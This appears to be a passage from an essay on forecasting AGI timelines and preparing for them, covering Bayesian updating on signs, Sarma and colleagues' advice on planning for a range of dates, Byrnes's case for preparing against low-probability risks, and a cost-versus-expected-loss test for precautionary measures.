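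Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should move a forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2036, and thinks a certain sign is four times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. The odds start at 3 to 7. Seeing the sign multiplies them by four, which makes them 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%. The factor of four is a judgement, and people can easily adjust it afterwards to protect their original view. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that rival schools agree in advance on what each result would mean and stake their reputations on it.

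Governments have been slow to react to signs like these. Sarma and colleagues note that AI passed professional exams and surpassed difficult benchmarks without any large change in policy. They prefer using the signs to keep reassessing the situation over setting automatic responses, because the importance of a threshold is hard to judge beforehand. However, companies hold much of the relevant data, especially about AI's role in AI research.

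Sarma and colleagues mainly advise planning for a range of dates, as defence planners prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without agreeing on its probability. Training government experts and building the capacity to test AI systems are useful whenever and however AGI arrives. Other measures make sense only on particular timelines, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to say which timelines they are assuming. They would base security measures on what AI can already do in tests, without waiting for companies to release it. Governments could wait for actual job losses before helping workers, but they would have to set up the programmes years earlier. If AGI arrives within a few years, many of these preparations will not be ready, which is a reason to start with the quickest ones.

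Byrnes similarly argues that a risk doesn't have to be certain, or even likely, to deserve preparation. People keep heaters away from curtains even though the house might not burn down. He suggests that a 10% chance of a serious threat justifies work on it, and that often 1% or less does too. He also rejects waiting until the time left before AGI equals the time needed to prepare, because we won't know either until it is too late. The sceptic replied that this was a separate question. If the world should prepare for AGI fifty years ahead, it should start now even if AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. That is correct, so someone can accept Byrnes's case for preparation without accepting his forecast.

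The case for preparation has limits, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is bad enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. A simple test is to compare the loss a measure causes, C, with p × L, where p is the probability that the measure will be needed and L is the loss it would then prevent. If L is twenty times C, the measure is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so it is worthwhile whether the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 20% or 50%. If L is only three times C, as it might be for a long halt to AI development that also delays new medicines, the measure is worthwhile at 50% but not at 20%.
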